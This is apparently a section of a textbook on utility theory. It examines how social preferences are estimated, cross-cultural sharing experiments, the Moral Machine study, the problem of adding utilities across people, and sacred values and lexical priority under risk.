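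Even a formula with all these terms may not separate them. Without exponents, we can describe Iris in two ways:

- She has a weight of 1 on her own payoff, 0.6 on the stranger's, and no penalties.
- She has a weight of 1.6 on her own payoff and none on the stranger's, loses 0.6 for each dollar she is ahead, and gains 0.6 for each dollar she is behind.

Both descriptions give every split the same utility. For example, a split of $8 and $2 is worth 9.2 under the first and 1.6 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 9.2 under the second. Separate penalties for being ahead and behind do not remove the ambiguity here, although Stanley and colleagues say they remove this kind of ambiguity. If all four weights are free to vary, we can always raise the weight on the stranger, lower the weight on the chooser and adjust the two penalties to compensate.

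In the winning formula, only the exponents distinguish altruism from a dislike of being ahead, and they are the hardest part to estimate. Stanley and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and checked how well their method recovered those parameters. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for the weight on the stranger, 0.60 for the penalty for being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the three exponents. Further simulations suggested that the group averages were more reliable than the individual estimates. The evidence that people weight themselves more than strangers is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that they mind being ahead more than being behind needs support from other experiments.

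### Does one person keep the same parameters?

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a demanding test of their own theory, which was to estimate each person's parameters in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in another. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports such a test with 72 students, who each played four games for real money. The analysis covers the 61 students whose answers gave a clear value for both parameters.

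To measure β, the researchers asked each student to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and an equal amount for both, which ranged from nothing to £20 each. If a student is indifferent when the equal amount is £12, then 20 − 20β = 12, so β is 0.4. They measured α with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers part of £20 and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. If a student is indifferent between accepting and rejecting £5, then 5 − 10α = 0, so α is 0.5.

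The two parameters were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 students minded being ahead more than being behind. These results only partly support the pattern that Stanley and colleagues describe, since most of the students did not show it.

Blanco and colleagues then used a game in which two players start with £10 each and can put money into a shared pot. Each £1 in the pot pays 70p to both of them. Contributing £1 therefore costs a player 30p and raises the other's earnings by £1 relative to hers, so the theory predicts that she will contribute nothing if her β is below 0.3. The theory was close on how many students would contribute nothing (it predicted 20, and 17 did) but mostly wrong about which ones. Thirteen of the 20 with a β below 0.3 put money in, and ten of the 17 who contributed nothing had a β above 0.3.

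The same thing happened with offers in the ultimatum game. The theory implies that the 33 students with a β above 0.5 should offer half, but only 18 of them did. Of the 26 students with a lower β, 11 also offered half, so a student's measured β made little difference to what they offered.

These results don't show that people lack stable values. Blanco and colleagues measured each parameter in a single game, so one careless answer could put someone in the wrong group. The games also involve different motives. A player may reject a low offer because she is angry at the person who made it rather than because she dislikes being behind. Blanco and colleagues note that most people choose quite consistently across versions of the dictator game. But a person's parameters stop predicting her choices when the type of game changes.

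Parameters for risk have a similar problem. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. The averages matched the usual account, in which people respond less and less to increases in money and too little to changes in probability. But the estimates varied widely from study to study. Known differences between the studies, such as the type of participant and the design of the experiment, explained about half of the variation in the curvature of utility and only about a fifth of the variation in how people weight probabilities. Imai and colleagues conclude that the parameters are a poor guide to what a new study will find.

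The method a study used to ask about risk was the most useful predictor of its estimates. For example, utility looked less curved when people worked through a list of choices than when they made separate choices between two options. Imai and colleagues compared studies rather than individuals, and the studies differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the method changed anyone's answers. If it did, the estimates partly reflect how people were asked about risk.

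### Noise that looks like a preference

Some differences between people may come from how carefully they answer. Suppose two children have the same attitude to risk, and both would take the safe option in seven rows of a ten-row list if they answered carefully. The first child answers every row carefully. The second guesses in 40 percent of the rows, picking the safe option half the time, so on average she takes it in 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 rows and looks more willing to take risks than the first. On a list where careful answers would include only three safe choices, she averages 3.8 and looks more cautious.

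Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, tried to separate attitudes from this kind of noise in 2,204 Chinese fifth graders. The children made 60 choices between gambles on tablet computers, for tokens that counted towards prizes. In the statistical model, each child guesses with some probability and otherwise compares the two gambles with an error that can lead her to choose the worse one. The errors and guesses can be typical of a particular child rather than independent from one choice to the next.

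This changed the comparison between boys and girls. The figures below are estimates of risk aversion, with higher numbers meaning more caution.

| Model | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model with independent errors | 0.845 | 0.946 |
| Adds lasting errors, guessing, IQ and personality | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Also lets risk aversion vary with the stakes | 0.862 | 0.669 |

In the standard model, girls are 12 percent more risk-averse than boys, as earlier research suggests. The difference disappears once the model allows for guessing and lasting errors. It then reverses under a more flexible utility function, with boys 29 percent more risk-averse than girls. Chavez and colleagues also found that IQ and personality had little direct effect on attitudes to risk, but a strong effect on how precisely children chose and how often they guessed.

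The reversal is uncertain. In a revised version of the paper, *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that girls are less risk-averse than boys for small gambles and more risk-averse for larger ones. The safer conclusion is that a single number for each sex hid differences in how the children answered and in how they responded to the size of the stakes.

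Researchers can also mistake a preference for noise. About 40 percent of the variation that Chavez and colleagues attribute to errors of judgement is a lasting tendency of the individual child, which they model as a steady lean towards one kind of option. They refer to boys with "unobserved traits favoring riskier choices", but a boy who repeatedly chooses the riskier gamble may simply like gambling. Whether we call this an error or a taste depends on the utility function we started with, because the error term includes whatever that function leaves out.

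The same doubt applies to the woman who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, found that caution over small stakes was less common among Chilean high school students with higher test scores, even after controlling for their parents' education and wealth. This fits the view that such caution is often a miscalculation, but the pattern could also arise if students with lower scores guess more and their guesses look like caution.

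### When the difference is in what people value

Expected utility theory allows people to want different things. Nadia and Victor can each maximise utility with their own α and β, just as one traveller can prefer Rome and another Paris. Averages can predict a group's behaviour even when they describe few of its members, as Blanco and colleagues found, and these averages differ between societies. But to say that Nadia values equality more than Victor does, we need to rule out other explanations of their choices.

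We could first offer them the $8 and $6 choice again a week later, reordering the options and mixing in other choices. If Victor takes the equal split half the time, his β of 0.1 was partly due to chance. If he keeps taking the $8, we should check his beliefs, because he may have assumed that the stranger was also getting a fee for taking part. Telling him that the stranger gets nothing else might change his choice without changing his values.

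We should vary the payoffs so that reducing inequality doesn't always help the stranger. Suppose Nadia can choose between $6 for herself with $10 for the stranger, and $6 each. If she chooses the equal split, she leaves the stranger $4 worse off, which concern for the stranger's income cannot explain. She might still be competitive, so we should also offer her a choice between $6 for herself with $2 for the stranger, and $6 each. A competitive person would choose the unequal split, and an egalitarian would choose the equal one. If Nadia chooses equality both times, and again in a different kind of game, her parameters probably describe something she cares about, although we may never be able to tell exactly what from her choices alone.

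## How societies differ in sharing and moral choices

Most people in experiments on sharing have been university students, who make similar choices from Pittsburgh to Tokyo. People in other societies sometimes divide money very differently, and a utility function can account for this in three ways. They may care about the same things to different degrees, so that only the parameters vary between societies. They may care about something extra, such as honour, purity or a duty to relatives, so that their function needs another term. Or they may have the same values but see the outcomes differently, as when one person regards $6 from a stranger as a windfall and another as a debt.

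### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Students offer 40 to 45 percent on average. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered about a quarter. Henrich, Boyd and a team of other anthropologists and economists then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They published a short report in 2001, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, and a full account in 2005, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*.

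The team ran the game with 564 pairs. Players did not know who their partners were, played only once, and divided the equivalent of at least a day's wages. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered the most, nearly 60 percent on average. The table gives some of the other results.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
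| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |

Different parameters could explain some of the differences between societies. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder values an offer of $2 out of $10 at 2 − 6α, where α is her penalty for each dollar she is behind, so she rejects it if α is above one third. The Hadza rejected 9 of their 21 offers of a fifth or less, and the Machiguenga rejected 1 of their 10. The same formula can describe both societies if more of the Hadza have a high α.

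Offers are harder to interpret, because they also depend on what the proposer expects the responder to reject. Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned proposers the most money in each society with enough data. The average offer was higher than this in every one, though clearly so in only about half. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, where the explanation requires the least risk aversion, proposers would have to value a 50% chance of winning $9 at only 4 cents.

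High offers in the ultimatum game may reflect pessimism about what other people will reject instead of generosity. In several societies, the average offer was just above the largest amount that a very pessimistic proposer might have expected a responder to reject. But three of the societies also played the dictator game, in which the recipient can't reject the offer, and people there still gave away between 20 and 32 percent on average.

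### Markets and cooperation

To explain the differences between societies, the field researchers ranked them by how much each economy depends on cooperation beyond the family, and separately by how much people buy and sell in markets. They made each ranking by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. They then combined the market ranking with rankings for settlement size and political complexity. Average offers were higher where cooperation and this combined market index were greater, and the two measures together account for 47 percent of the variation in average offers.

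That relationship is strong, but it rests on a few societies and on the judgement of people who had run the games. Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell whether markets make people share more or whether people who share more develop markets. Oddly, a person's own dealings with markets hardly matter. In six societies, people who worked for wages made much the same offers as people who didn't. Wage workers offered more only among the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya. If markets do encourage sharing with strangers, they probably do so by changing what a whole community expects.

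It isn't obvious which community that would be. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent on average and those in smaller camps offered 27 percent, although people move freely between camps. The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador live together and intermarry, and the researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same pool of responders. But Achuar proposers offered 43 percent and Quichua proposers offered 25 percent. Mongols and Kazakhs in Mongolia, however, played similarly, although their cultures and histories differ deeply.

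### Rejecting more than half

Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half the money, and responders rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. No reasonable choice of parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's formula reproduces this. A responder who accepts $6 out of $10 ends up $2 ahead of the proposer, so the formula values the offer at 6 − 2β, where β is her penalty for each dollar she is ahead. She would reject it only if β were above 3, but Fehr and Schmidt cap β at 1. Under the formula, proposers also have no reason to offer $6 instead of $5, since responders were no more likely to accept the larger offer.

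Henrich and colleagues point to local gift-giving customs. In Au and Gnau villages, people gain status by giving, and anyone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, takes on a strong obligation to repay it when and how the giver chooses. People therefore often refuse large gifts. A responder should reject an offer of $6 if accepting it creates a debt she would pay $7 to avoid.

The game doesn't show whether this refusal reflects a different view of the outcome or an additional value. The game was anonymous, so no proposer could have collected the debt. A responder who hadn't understood this might accept the money once someone explained it, which would mean she had refused because of a false belief about what she was getting. If she still refused, she would seem to value not taking large gifts for its own sake, and her utility function would need a term for that.

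A duty to relatives is just as hard to detect. Henrich suggests in the online magazine Evonomics that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favouring their families and local networks over strangers. But a player might value each dollar she keeps at 1.5, because she will share it with her family, and each dollar she gives away at 0.6. She would make the same choices as a player who values those dollars at 1 and 0.4. To tell a strong duty to kin from a weak concern for strangers, we would need a game in which a player could send money to her sister.

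The best evidence that people's view of a situation matters comes from the Orma. They also played a game in which four people put money into a shared pot, which the researcher doubled and divided equally. Players immediately named it "the harambee game", after the *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as a road or a school. Richer households are supposed to give more to a real harambee, and richer players put more into the pot. They did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which nobody had compared to a harambee. If richer Orma were simply more generous, they should have given more in both games. However, the result comes from only 24 men.

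### Six preferences in 76 countries

Studies of small societies are good for finding unusual behaviour but don't show how much people differ around the world. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90 percent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed a representative sample in each country, usually about 1,000 people.

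The Global Preference Survey covers patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, willingness to return favours (positive reciprocity) and willingness to punish unfair treatment (negative reciprocity). It uses 12 questions, which the researchers chose because the answers best predicted what people did in experiments with real money. To measure willingness to take risks, interviewers asked people to choose between a hypothetical sure payment and an even chance of a larger one or nothing. If someone chose the gamble, the next sure payment was higher, and if they chose the sure payment, the next one was lower. Five choices give a good estimate of the sure amount the person considers as good as the gamble. Interviewers also asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The researchers adjusted all sums of money to each country's median income.

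Country averages differed a great deal, but people within a country differed more. Differences between countries accounted for 13.5 percent of the total variation in patience, 9 percent for risk and 7 percent for negative reciprocity. Similarly, differences between the small-scale societies accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers.

A comparison of two people chosen at random, one from a typical country in sub-Saharan Africa and one from Western Europe, shows what such percentages mean. On average, sub-Saharan Africans in the survey were more willing to take risks than Western Europeans by 0.45 standard deviations. If the answers follow bell curves, the African will be more willing to take risks than the European about 63 percent of the time. The widest regional gap was in patience, between South America and a group of the United States, Canada and Australia. Even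 there, if the answers also follow bell curves, a random South American will be more patient than a random person from the other group about 24 percent of the time.

Some of the variation within countries is random error. If half the variation in answers were error, the true share of variation that lies between countries would be about twice as large, or roughly 20 percent on average. Falk and colleagues are confident that it is below 50 percent. Some of the variation within countries also reflects differences between regions. After accounting for sex, age and mathematical confidence, a person's region explains 4 to 9 percentage points more of the variation than their country does, depending on the preference.

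The survey can't show whether some societies have values that others lack, because it measures the same six traits everywhere and can only find differences in how much of each trait people have. A society with a strong sense of honour might score high on negative reciprocity because its members say they would take revenge, but the data wouldn't show whether they were motivated by honour or by a dislike of unfairness.

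### The same question in different places

Comparing countries also requires the questions to mean the same thing everywhere. Gallup translated each question into the local language and back again, and first tested the survey in 22 countries. One question in that test asked how willing people were to punish unfair behaviour, without saying who had suffered it. Some people found this confusing, so the researchers replaced it with two questions, one about unfairness to oneself and one about unfairness to others.

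Even when a question is translated well, people in different countries may interpret a self-rating differently. Suppose people in one country are bolder than people in another, but everyone rates their own boldness by comparison with their neighbours. Both countries could then average 5 out of 10, which would hide the difference. Or if people in one country think it boastful to call themselves brave, they could rate themselves lower than people elsewhere who are no bolder. Falk and colleagues avoid comparing countries on self-rated maths ability for this reason, but self-ratings also make up about half of their measure of risk-taking and all of their measures of trust and negative reciprocity.

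A choice between sums of money avoids the rating scale, but the answers depend on what people expect as well as what they value. To measure patience, interviewers asked whether people would prefer a payment today or a larger one in 12 months. Someone who cares about next year as much as today, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the later payment will never arrive, needs $125 next year to give up $100 now. She looks impatient only because she doubts she will be paid. Interviewers told people to assume no inflation, but the question didn't guarantee that the later payment would arrive.

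How patient a country appears can depend heavily on the survey question. The World Values Survey includes a question related to patience, about whether thrift is an important quality for children to learn. Across 60 countries, the answers have a correlation of only 0.09 with patience in the Global Preference Survey. An older index of "long-term orientation", based mainly on answers from IBM employees, has a correlation of 0.44, but it makes Eastern European and Asian countries look considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does.

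In almost every country surveyed, more patient people are more likely to save, and people more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed. This is good evidence that the survey questions rank people within a country sensibly. It is weaker evidence that they compare country averages correctly, because adding a point to everybody's answer in one country would leave all those relationships unchanged.

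### Whom should the car save?

The Moral Machine website asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each group had one to five characters, including children, elderly people, doctors, homeless people and pets. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was completely random and two focused on each of six features: number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The website also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate nine preferences at once.

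The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Each preference was measured as a difference in probability. For age it was 0.49, meaning that the probability of saving the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of saving the old, or roughly three-quarters against one quarter. This doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, because the same figure could arise if three-quarters of users always save the young or if every user saves them three-quarters of the time.

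Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 users. A statistical method that puts similar countries together produced three clusters:

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a strong preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. The same clusters appeared among users who relied only on the pictures, so translation probably didn't cause them.

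These are differences of degree, and some ways of presenting them exaggerate them. The website's maps rescale each preference so that the country where it is weakest gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for saving more lives as 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means only that it had the weakest preference, and Japanese users may still have clearly preferred saving more people.

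The most common objection to the study is that its users chose to take part. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) notes that most of those who answered a survey about themselves were under 30, and that men outnumbered women. Awad and colleagues agree that their samples may not represent each country. They reply that reweighting the data gave similar results, that users' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and that users in countries culturally closer to the United States made choices more like those of American users.

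This makes it unlikely that the clusters merely reflect who visited the website, but figures for individual countries can still be unreliable because some had only about 100 users. If each of those users completed one session, together they faced about 200 dilemmas focused on age, which gives a preference of 0.49 a margin of error of about ±0.12.

A more basic objection is that users could not choose to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but of those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 percent did so. Similarly, if an experimenter made the mother with one treat name a child and refused to let her toss a coin, we would learn nothing about how much she cares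 about fairness.

Awad and his colleagues replied that the other two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option didn't. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the equal-treatment option mentioned both saving and killing, and 92.6 percent of people still wanted the car to ignore sex. But 53.1 percent now preferred to save people who were obeying the law. Awad and his colleagues also had answers from more than 585,000 users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. These users tended to favour the young, but most often chose equal treatment for sex, fitness and social status.

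Equal treatment therefore looks like a term that the original design left out. We can't tell from these studies whether it varies between cultures, because Bigman and Gray sampled only two Western countries. It is also unclear whether a difference in values explains why users from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more willing to save pedestrians who cross illegally. Perhaps they care less about the law, or perhaps crossing on a red light doesn't count as much of an offence where everyone does it. If the second explanation is right, societies could have the same values but see different outcomes in the same picture.

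The website's scenarios also specified exactly who would die. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should divide risk among road users in ordinary traffic. The answers were very similar despite cultural differences. This may mean that cultures disagree less about small risks than about certain deaths, although the study covered far fewer countries than the website's 130.

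### Adding up different people's utilities

Even if we knew everyone's utility function, we could not simply average them to get one for a society. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have to choose a road, a school or a well for their village. We measure their utilities with the standard gamble, setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ruth gives the road 1, the school 0.6 and the well 0. Daniel ranks the options in the reverse order but also gives the school 0.6.

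| | Road | School | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Daniel | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Total with Ruth's numbers × 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total with Daniel's numbers × 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The school wins at first. But a utility scale has no natural unit, so we can multiply all of Ruth's numbers by 4 and they will describe her preferences just as well. The road then wins. If we multiply Daniel's numbers instead, the well wins. The choice of scale can therefore make any of the three projects win, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

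The missing assumption is how many of Daniel's units of utility equal one of Ruth's. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of utilities but doesn't determine the weights.

Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to each person, even though Ruth may merely find the road convenient while Daniel walks for an hour every day to fetch water. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a dam that would flood Ruth's house and is no better or worse than the road for Daniel. The dam is now Ruth's worst option. If the well is as good to her as a 90 percent chance of the road and a 10 percent chance of the dam, her utilities become 1 for the road, 0.96 for the school and 0.9 for the well. The totals are then 1 for the road, 1.56 for the school and 1.9 for the well. Adding the dam has changed the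 winner from the school to the well, even though both people rank the dam last or joint last.

Voting is a way to combine people's preferences without adding their utilities. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter with its own weights on the same 24 moral features. A country approves a policy for self-driving cars if the policy agrees with it on more than half of the dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. Multiplying all of a country's weights by 4 doesn't change which group it would save in any dilemma, so checking whether a policy and a country agree on a dilemma requires no exchange rate between countries' utilities.

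But voting ignores how much each voter has at stake, and somebody still has to decide how high a rating must be to count as approval. If Ruth and Daniel each approve every project they rate at 0.5 or more, the school wins with two votes. If approval requires 0.7, the school gets no votes and the road ties with the well.

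## Values people refuse to trade or cannot rank

Ruth and Daniel's village could not add up their utilities without deciding how many of Daniel's units equal one of Ruth's. One person can have the same trouble comparing her own values. She may refuse to say how much money would make up for losing something sacred, or be unable to rank two appealing careers. Expected utility theory puts all of a person's outcomes on one scale, which may be why it doesn't fit these cases.

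### Prices that offend

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. They call exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off.

In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, such as paying for food or a lawyer, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The few libertarians hardly minded any of them, while Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. The students could also offer to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just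 read the list of taboo purchases (about 5.6 out of 7, against 4.4 for those asked before reading it).

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy. Within each version, the story also varied in whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny.

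When Robert had to choose between Johnny and the money, people were most outraged if he thought for a long time and then kept the money (5.71). Even when he saved the boy, they were more outraged if he had to think it over (about 3.4) than if he did so at once (1.51). But when the choice was between two boys, people were less outraged by a slow decision (3.18) than by a quick one (4.37).

Tetlock and his colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Part of being a friend or a parent is refusing to put a price on the relationship, so someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is already failing as a friend. We could fit this into a utility function by treating "Johnny saved at once" and "Johnny saved after an hour of calculation" as different outcomes. That would be awkward for anyone who uses the theory as a guide, because following it means comparing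 the utilities of both options, and people object to making that comparison here.

The outrage also depends on how the choice is described. A hospital could save other children with $1 million of equipment, which would make Robert's decision a choice between lives. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

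### Land, money and apologies

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned people with far more at stake than the students had in Robert's hospital. They were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise on the main issues, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. These moral absolutists, as the researchers call them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the Palestinian students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

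Each person responded to one of three hypothetical peace deals, which the researchers assigned at random. In one of the settlers' surveys the deals were:

- Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank, absorbs no refugees, and there are two states.
- The same deal, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The same deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

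The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. The pattern held when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter of those under the plain deal. An Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students. People offered a concession were no more confident that the deal would work, so they probably weren't just responding to a better chance of peace.

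These were reactions to imaginary deals, and people who feel angrier about an offer might still accept it. But the result is hard to explain by saying that absolutists always put land first and money second. The first two deals are equal on land and the second is better on money, so the second should be slightly more welcome. To explain the anger, the utility function has to distinguish giving up land from selling it, much as the mother distinguishes a treat won by a fair toss from one given by decree. We could test this explanation, because if people object to being bought, the same $1 billion should cause less anger when it arrives a year later with no connection to the deal.

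### When any risk of a death decides everything

An absolute ranking may still describe other refusals. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of someone who would let any number of people have a mild headache rather than take one innocent life.

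If a death is worse than any number of equally bad headaches, no finite utility is low enough for it. But if we set its utility at minus infinity, we can no longer compare risks of death. Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20 percent, 1 percent and 1 in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility.

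A pair of numbers works better than a single number. Let a death be (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. The drugs are then worth (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best. Using these pairs means giving up the continuity axiom. A headache is worse than no harm and better than a death, so the axiom requires some chance of death to be exactly as bad as the headache. No chance of death meets that requirement here, because any chance above zero is worse than the headache and a chance of zero is better.

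This has absurd consequences for ordinary life. A friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive is worth (−0.00000001, 0) and the headache (0, −1), so driving is worse and the friend has to go without painkillers. The same would be true for a million friends with headaches. Two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk of death, so headaches would hardly ever affect a decision.

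Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of handling risk creates problems for someone who ranks one value absolutely above another. If she refuses any risk to the higher value, she can hardly do anything. If she protects it only against harm that is certain, the ranking never applies, because almost nothing is certain. If she ignores risks below some threshold, she may approve of several actions separately but not together. For example, if her threshold is 2 in 100 million and each drive to the pharmacy carries a risk of 1 in 100 million, she may drive there once but may not plan to drive there three times. Huemer applies the same point to an absolute rule against knowingly punishing an innocent person. A judge who is nearly certain of each defendant's guilt may convict each of them, but over thousands of trials the courts will almost certainly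 punish someone innocent.

Other philosophers think that ignoring small risks can work. Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that absolute rankings can give satisfactory guidance in a risky world, and Smith builds on that paper. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single risk. Suppose a friend's painkiller has to come from a pile of 100 million pills, one of which is poisoned. If we list the outcomes pill by pill, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million and falls below the threshold, so we would ignore all of them, including the harmless ones. Smith proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would need some special explanation, but drawing the poisoned pill would not, because one of the pills had to be poisoned. This separates the two cases, but it also means that two equally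 probable risks can count differently, which is a large change to a theory built on probabilities.

Smith mentions, but does not favour, a way to keep utility a single finite number. Let the first headache have a utility of −1, the second add −½, the third −¼ and so on. Any number of headaches then adds up to less than 2 units of harm, so a death at −1,000,000 is worse than all of them, and continuity holds. A 1 in 100 million risk of death adds only 0.01 units of expected harm, so the drive to the pharmacy is still worthwhile. But the thirtieth person's headache counts for almost nothing because 29 other people have one too. With these numbers, preventing a billion headaches could not justify a 1 in 500,000 chance of one death.

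### How absolute are the refusals?

All these additions to the theory are unnecessary if people who say "never" mean something weaker. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether they do. They call a value protected if someone says no benefit could be great enough to justify acting against it.

An interviewer first asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. Students gave the absolute answer 57 percent of the time. For each of those answers, the interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make the action acceptable. The students thought of one about half the time, but changed only about 10 percent of their absolute answers.

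In a later experiment with 63 people, the challenge was more effective. The share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent on the questions that people had to reconsider, and stayed the same on the others. Of the 51 absolute answers that were challenged, 17 changed. In 16 of the 34 that did not change, the person had just named an exception and still said that no benefit could be great enough.

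Many of the exceptions were trades within one kind of value, such as causing the loss of one species to save several. These trades are consistent with an absolute ranking, since people with such a ranking can still compare deaths with deaths. They are also consistent with the other studies, in which people tolerated a choice between two boys and a concession that matched one sacred claim with another.

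The results on risk are stronger evidence against an absolute ranking. In one experiment, 49 people acted as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
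|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Approval among people with a protected value falls as the risk to it rises, as it does for everyone else. If they refused every risk, all the numbers in the last column would be zero. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They also suggest the less dismissive explanation that people treat a risk of 1 in 10 million as zero, much as Smith recommends.

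"Weakly held" seems too strong for the students' answers, two-thirds of which didn't change when challenged, and it doesn't obviously apply to the absolutists among the settlers and refugees, whose commitments affected where they lived. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Ginges and his colleagues tested those commitments by adding benefits rather than by asking for exceptions. The safest reading is that many people who refuse a trade are setting a very high price or ruling out a sale, and that few would protect the value no matter what they had to give up once they thought about small risks.

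A large number may be the wrong addition for another reason. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor what anyone else does to the forests. These people care about whether they take part in the destruction, as well as about the forests. A utility function can give "I took part" a finite weight as a feature of the outcome and still satisfy all four axioms.

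### Two careers and a small raise

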